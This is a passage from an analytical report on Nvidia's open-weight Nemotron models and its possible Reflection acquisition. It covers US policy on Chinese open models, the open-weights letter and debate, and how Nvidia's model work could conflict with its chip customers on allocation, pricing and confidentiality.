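Such restrictions looked possible in July 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. US officials considered limiting government purchases and issuing cybersecurity warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them, according to an Axios report relayed in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also considered in 2025 adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would cut off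 American access to their technology without a licence.

Four days after that report, 25 companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Huang shared it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the press often called it Huang's letter. Huang later described himself as a co-author, while the programmer Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), credits Microsoft with shepherding it.

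The signatories argued that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and avoid "premature restrictions". They did not mention China by name.

They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, but accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern. Nvidia has its own reason to care about distillation because it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra partly on output from Chinese models.

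The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir and Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Google and OpenAI had joined by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), which left Anthropic as the main holdout. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Reflection, Poolside, Groq, SpaceX and Amazon.

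AMD and Intel also signed the letter, which predicts that open weights will increase competition among "cloud chips" as well as among model developers. That prediction gives AMD and Intel a good reason to support the letter, but it is slightly odd for Nvidia to endorse. Nvidia presumably expects to gain more from a bigger market than it loses to competitors. It would also supply many of the chips if the government paid for researchers' computing.

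By November the administration was considering a milder measure. Officials had discussed making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule would apply to Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. In September, Congress had also advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

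On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. Their staff had spent seven months examining why American companies use them, using documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform close to the frontier, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at a similar price.

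The chairmen compare this to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They warn that Chinese developers have begun to tighten their licences for large users, and that Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its most advanced models from foreigners. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using that version even if China withholds the next one. But a model is harder to trace than a radio mast once other developers have modified and renamed it.

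The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to have government agencies use those developers' models.

This would suit Reflection very well, since the Trump administration already hopes it will rival the cheap Chinese models. Free federal computing would make Reflection less dependent on Nvidia's money, although the government would probably buy Nvidia's chips to provide it. If Nvidia tried to buy Reflection, it could also cite the report to regulators as evidence that the country needs a better-funded open-weight developer. The recommendations don't bind the administration, and the chairmen made them just after Trump returned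 from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping.

### The security case for limits

The main argument for limits on open weights applies to American models as much as Chinese ones. Developers cannot control the copies people download, and the House committee's report says removing a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

The report also has evidence that such models are becoming dangerous. In September 2026, an unnamed American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM, could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as the American model Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Soon afterwards, hackers broke into several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese attack tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

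The letter's signatories accept that nobody can recall released weights, but argue that defenders need equally capable models, as Hugging Face did during the July attack on its platform. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that wide access could just as easily help attackers more than defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help somebody make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

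Amodei nevertheless opposes a ban on open-weight models. He points out that barring American businesses from using them would not stop criminals from downloading them. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This seems a better answer to the security problem than restricting models by country of origin, because it addresses what a model can do. Open-weight models have to be tested before release because the weights cannot be recalled afterward.

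Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheap open ones threaten its prices. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it could lose customers if releasing those models were strictly limited. Amodei's tests would probably be a small burden for Nvidia now, because Nemotron is well behind the best models, but a larger one if Nemotron caught up. He also wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China, which would hurt Nvidia much more directly. These financial interests don't make either company's argument wrong, but they are a good reason for someone else to do the testing.

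### Why own a developer?

Most of the proposed motives do not require Nvidia to own a model developer. If cheap models increase demand for chips, they do so no matter who makes them. Nvidia could instead give several startups money or chips on condition that they publish their weights under a permissive licence and make their models run well on its hardware.

That would also be much cheaper. Buying the rest of Reflection might cost about $25 billion, enough to pay its SpaceX rent for nearly 14 years. The same sum could cover similar rents for ten developers for well over a year, and Nvidia would not have to guess which one would succeed.

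A developer funded by grants may stop publishing its models when the money runs out. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Catanzaro for Interconnects, gave the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg made a strong case for open models and then changed his mind. Nvidia had built many of its earlier Nemotron models on Meta's Llama, so it knows the risk of relying on another company's plans. A long contract or a right to stop a rival from buying the startup would reduce that risk, but ownership gives Nvidia more certainty.

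Chip design is the better reason for a closer tie. Reflection's engineers know which experiments failed and where thousands of GPUs sat idle during reinforcement learning. Nvidia can learn little of this from finished weights, and a grant would not oblige the engineers to share all of it. Nvidia could get that knowledge by hiring them and licensing their unpublished work, as it did with Poolside. Buying the whole company would also give Nvidia control over Reflection's customers and future releases, which it does not need to design better chips.

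## Conflicts with chip customers that build their own models

The more Nvidia invests in models, the more it competes with companies that buy its chips. How much this matters to a customer depends on what the customer sells and where else it can get chips.

### Three groups of customers

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. A free Nvidia model competes with them mainly for routine work, such as sorting a company's emails, where the buyer does not need the best model. Both labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so they often deal with Nvidia indirectly.

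Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also develop models. They buy huge quantities of Nvidia's chips and design their own chips too. A free Nvidia model partly benefits Google, Amazon and Microsoft because they sell cloud computing. Amazon, for example, may sell less of its own Nova model, but it can charge customers for using the computers that run Nemotron. Meta competes with Nvidia more directly because it released an open-weight model in October.

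Startups such as Mistral and Reflection have the most to lose. Like Nvidia, they publish weights, but they have no chip business or other large business to pay for the next model.

### How much Nvidia depends on its largest customers

In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia disclosed that one direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue, or about $15 billion. Over the six months to July, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, a combined 44%, or about $78 billion. Nvidia did not name them.

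A direct customer is the company that places the order with Nvidia, which can be a cloud company or a Taiwanese manufacturer that builds racks for one. In its annual report, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

The direct-customer figures also fluctuate. Companies normally have to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of revenue, so at least two of the three large buyers must have dropped below 10% in the May–July quarter. Over the same period, sales to Taiwan-based companies rose from $12 billion to $27 billion, while sales to US-based ones fell slightly. Some American companies may have begun ordering through Taiwanese manufacturers, which would change the recorded buyer but not the data centres that received the chips.

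Nvidia's hyperscale category is a better measure of its dependence on big technology companies. These customers provided 52% of all revenue in the October quarter and 56% of data-centre revenue. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), sales to other data-centre customers grew 195% in a year, while total data-centre sales grew 110%. These figures imply that the hyperscale share of data-centre revenue fell from about 69% a year earlier to 56%.

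This seems to conflict with The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers*, which describes Nvidia's sales as increasingly dependent on a handful of buyers, some of which may cut back over time. Both can be true, because neoclouds often rent to the same few companies. For example, CoreWeave has rented much of its capacity to Microsoft and OpenAI. Either way, Nvidia can't risk alienating many of these customers at once.

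### Who gets scarce chips first

A lab that waits an extra six months for scarce chips may release its next model six months late. Nvidia acknowledged "certain supply constraints" in its August filing, so it still has to choose whose orders to fill first.

Nvidia clearly has some discretion over who gets its chips. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, said in 2024 that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for more GPUs over dinner. In February that year Jonathan Ross, who then ran Groq and now works for Nvidia, told The Wall Street Journal that companies would deny having met him, for fear that Nvidia would deliver their chips late. Ross was selling a competing chip, so his account needs some caution. Huang told analysts the same month that Nvidia allocates its chips fairly.

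The Justice Department has reportedly asked about allocation too, in relation to customers who also buy Nvidia's networking equipment. But these concerns all involve customers' dealings with other hardware suppliers. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has delayed chips to any customer because it was building a competing model, and the labs with the strongest models have been among the quickest to add capacity.

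Nvidia's own model teams also use a little capacity. The company has committed to spend about $8 billion renting cloud capacity for its AI research in the 2028 financial year, less than 2% of its data-centre sales at the October-quarter rate. Giving all of it up would make little difference to OpenAI or Google.

### Prices and contract terms

Nvidia could also charge a competing lab more for the same equipment. Nobody has produced evidence that it has done so, though outsiders could easily miss it because Nvidia's prices to individual customers are private.

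Nvidia's publicly reported price rises look like a response to higher costs. Digital Citizen cites reports of 15% to 17% increases on some 2027 systems and links them to more expensive memory and manufacturing. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also links rising costs to a revised pricing strategy for the 2028 financial year. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, whereas it would probably expect the margin to rise if it were mainly exploiting its customers.

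A general price rise still affects competing developers more than Nvidia. Digital Citizen puts the extra cost at about $5 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. If that applied to all five gigawatts OpenAI agreed in February to use, it would add $25 billion, equal to most of Nvidia's investment in OpenAI.

Nvidia can make a rack that sells for $8 million for roughly $2 million. The concern under European competition law is a **margin squeeze**, in which a dominant supplier charges so much for an input, and so little for its own finished product, that competitors who need the input cannot make a profit. US courts are much less receptive to such claims. Nvidia's cost advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. If another customer would pay $8 million for the rack, using it for Nemotron means losing that sale, and when Nvidia rents computers from a cloud company, the rent reflects their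 full price.

The evidence of unequal contract terms is firmer. Nvidia guarantees property leases for OpenAI and some neoclouds but expects large cloud companies to arrange their own sites. The difference seems to follow from the customers' finances, since Microsoft can borrow cheaply without help. In August Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large investors, who would set up financing platforms to raise over $500 billion for its partners' and customers' data centres. A startup whose best chance of a loan is through one of these platforms will find it harder to buy AMD chips, even if Nvidia never forbids it.

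OpenAI's near-exclusive use of Nvidia's equipment at its Ohio site comes closest to an outright restriction. It limits OpenAI's choice of chips there but doesn't restrict its models, and OpenAI got Nvidia's guarantee in return.

### Early access to new hardware

A developer that gets a new generation of chips early can train a larger model for the same money and has more time to adapt its software. Nvidia's own researchers always have a head start, as they did with four-bit training, because they work with the chip's designers years before launch.

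Nvidia does not seem to have made its strongest competitors wait for chips. Secwatch.observer lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as the clouds where the new Vera Rubin racks were shipping in November. Google develops Gemini and sells its own AI chips, so it would be an obvious target for delays. Amazon is not on the list, but its own building schedule could explain that.

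Labs can also influence the design of later chips. When Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025, the two companies said they would tune Claude for Nvidia's chips and tune Nvidia's future chips for Anthropic's work. Mistral probably gets less attention from Nvidia, if only because it buys fewer chips. Nvidia's head start has not given it a leading model so far.

### Customers' confidential plans

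To get good service from Nvidia, customers have to reveal information that would be useful to Nvidia's own model team, Nemotron. Nvidia can tell from an order for 100,000 GPUs roughly how large a model the customer could train and when. A customer's engineers may also have to explain how their model works when they ask for help with slow software.

No customer has publicly accused Nvidia of passing such information to its model researchers, and confidentiality agreements normally forbid it. But Nvidia says a main reason it builds models is to understand chip design better, so it wants its chip designers and model researchers to talk to each other rather than be strictly separated.

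Nvidia takes this kind of risk seriously when it is the customer. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen* reported that large companies were demanding guarantees that Anthropic and OpenAI would not learn from their intellectual property, or were using the labs' models less. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) named Nvidia among the companies that might stop using the models without such guarantees.

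Nvidia had not banned Claude completely. 黃 (2026), in *輝達對Anthropic踩煞車！限制Claude碰敏感業務 Palantir、國防巨頭也出手*, relayed that Nvidia staff could still use Claude Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, but used Nemotron for important internal jobs, such as monitoring the supply chain. The restrictions reflect fears about what Anthropic might do and are not evidence that it misused anything. Although Nvidia is a shareholder in Anthropic, it evidently did not think a contract and a friendly relationship were enough protection. Anthropic could reasonably feel the same about its chip orders.

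### Free models that lower customers' prices

Nvidia's free models can hurt a developer even if Nvidia treats it fairly as a chip customer. Suppose a startup spends $120 million a year on training and sells 400 million tasks, each of which needs $0.40 of computing. It has to charge $0.70 a task to break even. If Nvidia releases an equally good model for free, a cloud company can offer the same task for $0.50, because it has no training costs to recover. The startup would lose $80 million a year if it matched that price.

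Nvidia switched from Claude to Nemotron for sensitive work, a small example of a free model taking business from a closed one. A bank or hospital might also accept a weaker model for sensitive work.

Nemotron itself probably does little damage to OpenAI and Anthropic at present. Chinese open-weight models are stronger and would put pressure on prices even if Nvidia stopped releasing models. Nvidia would become a more serious threat if its models caught up with the Chinese ones, since it could win the American government agencies and companies that avoid Chinese models.

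Those are the customers Reflection and Mistral want. Mistral can limit the damage by selling its own versions of the base model it is building with Nvidia, along with support for European clients, but its competitors can do the same. Of the five possible harms, this is the most likely to affect the open-weight startups, but there are no public figures on how much revenue Nemotron has cost any of them.

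### Would withholding chips pay?

Competition authorities usually ask whether a supplier could gain from foreclosure, which here would mean withholding chips from a competing developer. Nvidia would lose the profit on those chips and gain whatever it earns when some of the rival's customers move to its free model.

The condition for foreclosure to pay is:

gain from customers who switch > value of the order × gross margin × share of the chips left unsold

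Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab orders $10 billion of chips, on which Nvidia would make a gross profit of $7.5 billion. Nvidia refuses the order, and the lab runs short of computing power and loses $4 billion of sales. Customers move $1 billion of that spending to services that use Nemotron. Those services order $400 million of Nvidia chips, which would bring a gross profit of $300 million, and pay Nvidia $50 million for software support.

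| Invented example | Severe shortage | Slight surplus | Large surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of refused chips Nvidia sells to others | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Profit lost on unsold chips | $0 | $0.75bn | $7.5bn |
| Support fees from customers who switch | $0.05bn | $0.05bn | $0.05bn |
| Extra chip profit from customers who switch | $0 | $0.3bn | $0.3bn |
| Net result for Nvidia | +$0.05bn | −$0.40bn | −$7.15bn |

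In a severe shortage, Nvidia loses no sales by refusing the lab, because another customer buys the chips. But it also gains almost nothing, because it was already selling every chip it could make and has no extra chips to sell to the Nemotron services. In a surplus, the Nemotron services bring in some chip sales, but far fewer than Nvidia gave up. With these numbers, refusing the lab stops being profitable once Nvidia fails to resell about 5% of the order.

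If the lab responded by moving $1 billion of orders a year to another supplier for three years after the shortage ended, Nvidia would lose $2.25 billion of gross profit, or 45 times what it gained. Nvidia would also have given competition authorities strong evidence against it.

A shortage makes it easier for a supplier to drop a customer that has become a rival. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding startup Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Anthropic could use the freed capacity for other customers, so it lost little revenue. Unlike Nvidia, though, Anthropic sold a paid product that competed with OpenAI's.

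If Nvidia charged for a closed model and kept half of the $1 billion as profit, its gain in the severe shortage would be $500 million instead of $50 million. Buying Reflection could raise the gain a little, since Reflection plans to sell hosting and customisation, but that business is tiny compared with Nvidia's chip sales.

Delayed shipments are a more realistic worry than a refusal to sell. Nvidia could deliver a competitor's racks three months late, blame a memory shortage and still collect the full price. During a shortage, this would cost Nvidia little and be very hard to prove. But promoting a free model would be a weak motive for doing it.

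Nvidia has a much stronger reason to discourage customers from using other chips than from building their own models, and it would have that reason even if it had never trained a model. If a delay in supplying chips persuaded a company to drop a plan for $10 billion of its own chips and buy Nvidia's later, Nvidia would make $7.5 billion. Google and Amazon therefore have more reason to worry about Nvidia's reaction to their chips than to their models.

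### Customers' own chips and other suppliers

Google has the strongest alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its tensor processing unit (TPU) has large grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, which avoids many slow memory accesses. Google trains Gemini on TPUs and rents them to other companies. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. In April 2026 it agreed to use several more gigawatts from 2027.

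Amazon's Trainium chips are also a large business. Amazon opened a data-centre project for Anthropic in 2025 with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon still plans to make its future Trainium4 chip work with NVLink, Nvidia's technology for connecting chips.

Microsoft and Meta depend more on Nvidia. Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 inference chip in January 2026 and said the chip delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware Microsoft was then using. Meta has mostly used its own MTIA chips to rank posts and ads, but plans to use later versions to generate text and images. In February 2026, Meta agreed to buy up to six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, about a week after announcing a deal for millions of Nvidia GPUs.

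| Company | Alternative to Nvidia | Announced scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Own TPUs | Up to 1 million for Anthropic, plus its own use |
| Amazon | Own Trainium chips | 2 gigawatts for OpenAI; up to 5 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Own Maia 200 | No total announced |
| Meta | Own MTIA chips; AMD | Up to 6 gigawatts from AMD |
| OpenAI | Own chip, designed with Broadcom | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 |
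| OpenAI | AMD; Trainium; Cerebras | 6, 2 and 0.75 gigawatts |
| Anthropic | TPUs and Trainium | As for Google and Amazon |
| Mistral, Reflection | Rented TPUs, Trainium or AMD chips | No comparable plans |

OpenAI's plans add up to nearly 19 gigawatts of computing capacity without Nvidia's GPUs, compared with the five gigawatts of Nvidia capacity it committed to in February. Most of the 19 gigawatts is planned for later years, and OpenAI still has to find the money. The first deployments under the AMD and Broadcom agreements are due in the second half of 2026. But OpenAI can use a credible plan in negotiations with Nvidia before the chips arrive.

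Anthropic is better protected than any other independent lab because it already runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. If Nvidia delivered late, Anthropic could move some work to the other two, but it would then depend more on Google and Amazon, which also develop competing models.

A startup can rent the same chips, but switching is harder for a small team. It has to rewrite the fast low-level code, track down errors that appear only on the new hardware and repeat the speed tests. In Fierce Network's *Analysts split on whether rumored Nvidia-Hugging Face deal is a good thing*, Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum says AMD needs to make open models as simple to deploy on its chips as Nvidia does. Otherwise developers will keep choosing Nvidia, where everything already works together.

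All these alternatives also need memory and advanced manufacturing, often from the same few suppliers that Nvidia uses. Nvidia added $111 billion to its supply commitments in the October quarter, bringing them to $390 billion. At its current margins, those commitments could support around $1.5 trillion of sales, or more than three years of data-centre revenue at the October-quarter rate.

Nvidia says it needs these supplies to meet demand, which is plausible because its sales are growing so fast. But if it has reserved most of the spare memory, Google and AMD will find it harder to make more chips, whatever Nvidia intends. This could limit customers' alternatives more than Nvidia's decisions about whose racks to ship first. The concern is unconfirmed because the split of memory supplies between Nvidia and its competitors is not public.

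### Cloud companies that compete with their customers

Many technology companies buy from a competitor. Nvidia's position with OpenAI is similar to Amazon's with Netflix, which runs its streaming service on Amazon's cloud even though Amazon owns Prime Video. Amazon earns money from Netflix whichever service a viewer watches, and sabotaging one cloud customer would frighten thousands of others.

Netflix could move from Amazon's cloud to another, though at great expense. An AI lab that needs 100,000 of the newest GPUs may find that no supplier other than Nvidia has enough. In other ways a cloud customer is more exposed than a chip buyer, because the cloud company can see how much computing the customer uses every hour and can switch the service off, while Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold.

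Amazon's online shop is a less comforting precedent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers to develop Amazon's own products. Amazon said this would break its rules. In 2022 it promised the European Commission that it would not use sellers' private data to compete with them. The regulator evidently did not think an internal rule was enough, and Nvidia's customers also have to rely mainly on contracts and internal rules.

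Amazon's cloud business has also put pressure on companies that give their software away. Elastic developed the free search program Elasticsearch and made money from hosting and support. Amazon sold its own hosted version, and in 2021 Elastic changed its licence to stop cloud companies from doing that. Amazon then published a free alternative based on the last open version. Elastic survived, but it had to compete with a much richer company offering nearly the same product. Mistral could face much the same situation, with Nvidia supplying the free alternative and any cloud company hosting it.

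Nvidia has competed with its cloud customers before. In 2023 it launched DGX Cloud, which rented out Nvidia computers in other companies' data centres under Nvidia's own name. It later reportedly scaled back its efforts to win outside customers and used much of the capacity for its own researchers. In 2025 it bought Lepton AI, which rented GPU servers from cloud companies and sublet them to developers using open models. Before the purchase, The Information noted that it would put Nvidia in direct competition with companies such as Together AI. The retreat from DGX Cloud suggests that large customers can make Nvidia back off when it enters their main business. They have less reason to object to a free model, because they can sell it themselves.

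### What the companies have said

No large chip customer appears to have complained publicly about Nemotron, the Poolside deal or the Reflection talks. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI signed the July letter supporting open-weight models, though it did not mention that Nvidia both sells chips and develops models. Mistral and Thinking Machines have joined Nvidia's coalition and taken its money, which gives them good reasons to keep any doubts private.

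Customers' public silence is fairly weak evidence that they are content. A lab waiting for chips would be unwise to attack its supplier in the press, and it can talk to the Justice Department in confidence. But Google and Microsoft objected when Nvidia tried to buy Arm, so large customers will oppose Nvidia if they think the threat is serious enough. However, Google and Microsoft depended much less on Nvidia's chips in 2020.

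Nvidia has addressed favouritism mainly in connection with its investments. When it announced the OpenAI letter of intent in September 2025, it said it would keep treating every customer as a top priority, whether or not it owned shares in them. It published no allocation rules with this general assurance, so outsiders cannot check it. The assurance also does not specify how Nvidia would treat a customer whose models compete with its own.

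When asked on the August 2026 earnings call whether the rise of open models was good for Nvidia, Huang said he was happy "so long as models succeed" and that both open and closed models were increasing Nvidia's sales. His claim is believable while chips are selling out. OpenAI and Anthropic can probably rely on Nvidia wanting them to succeed for some time, because they buy far more computing than Nemotron's users do. Mistral or an independent Reflection can rely on this less, since Nvidia would still sell chips to whoever took their customers.
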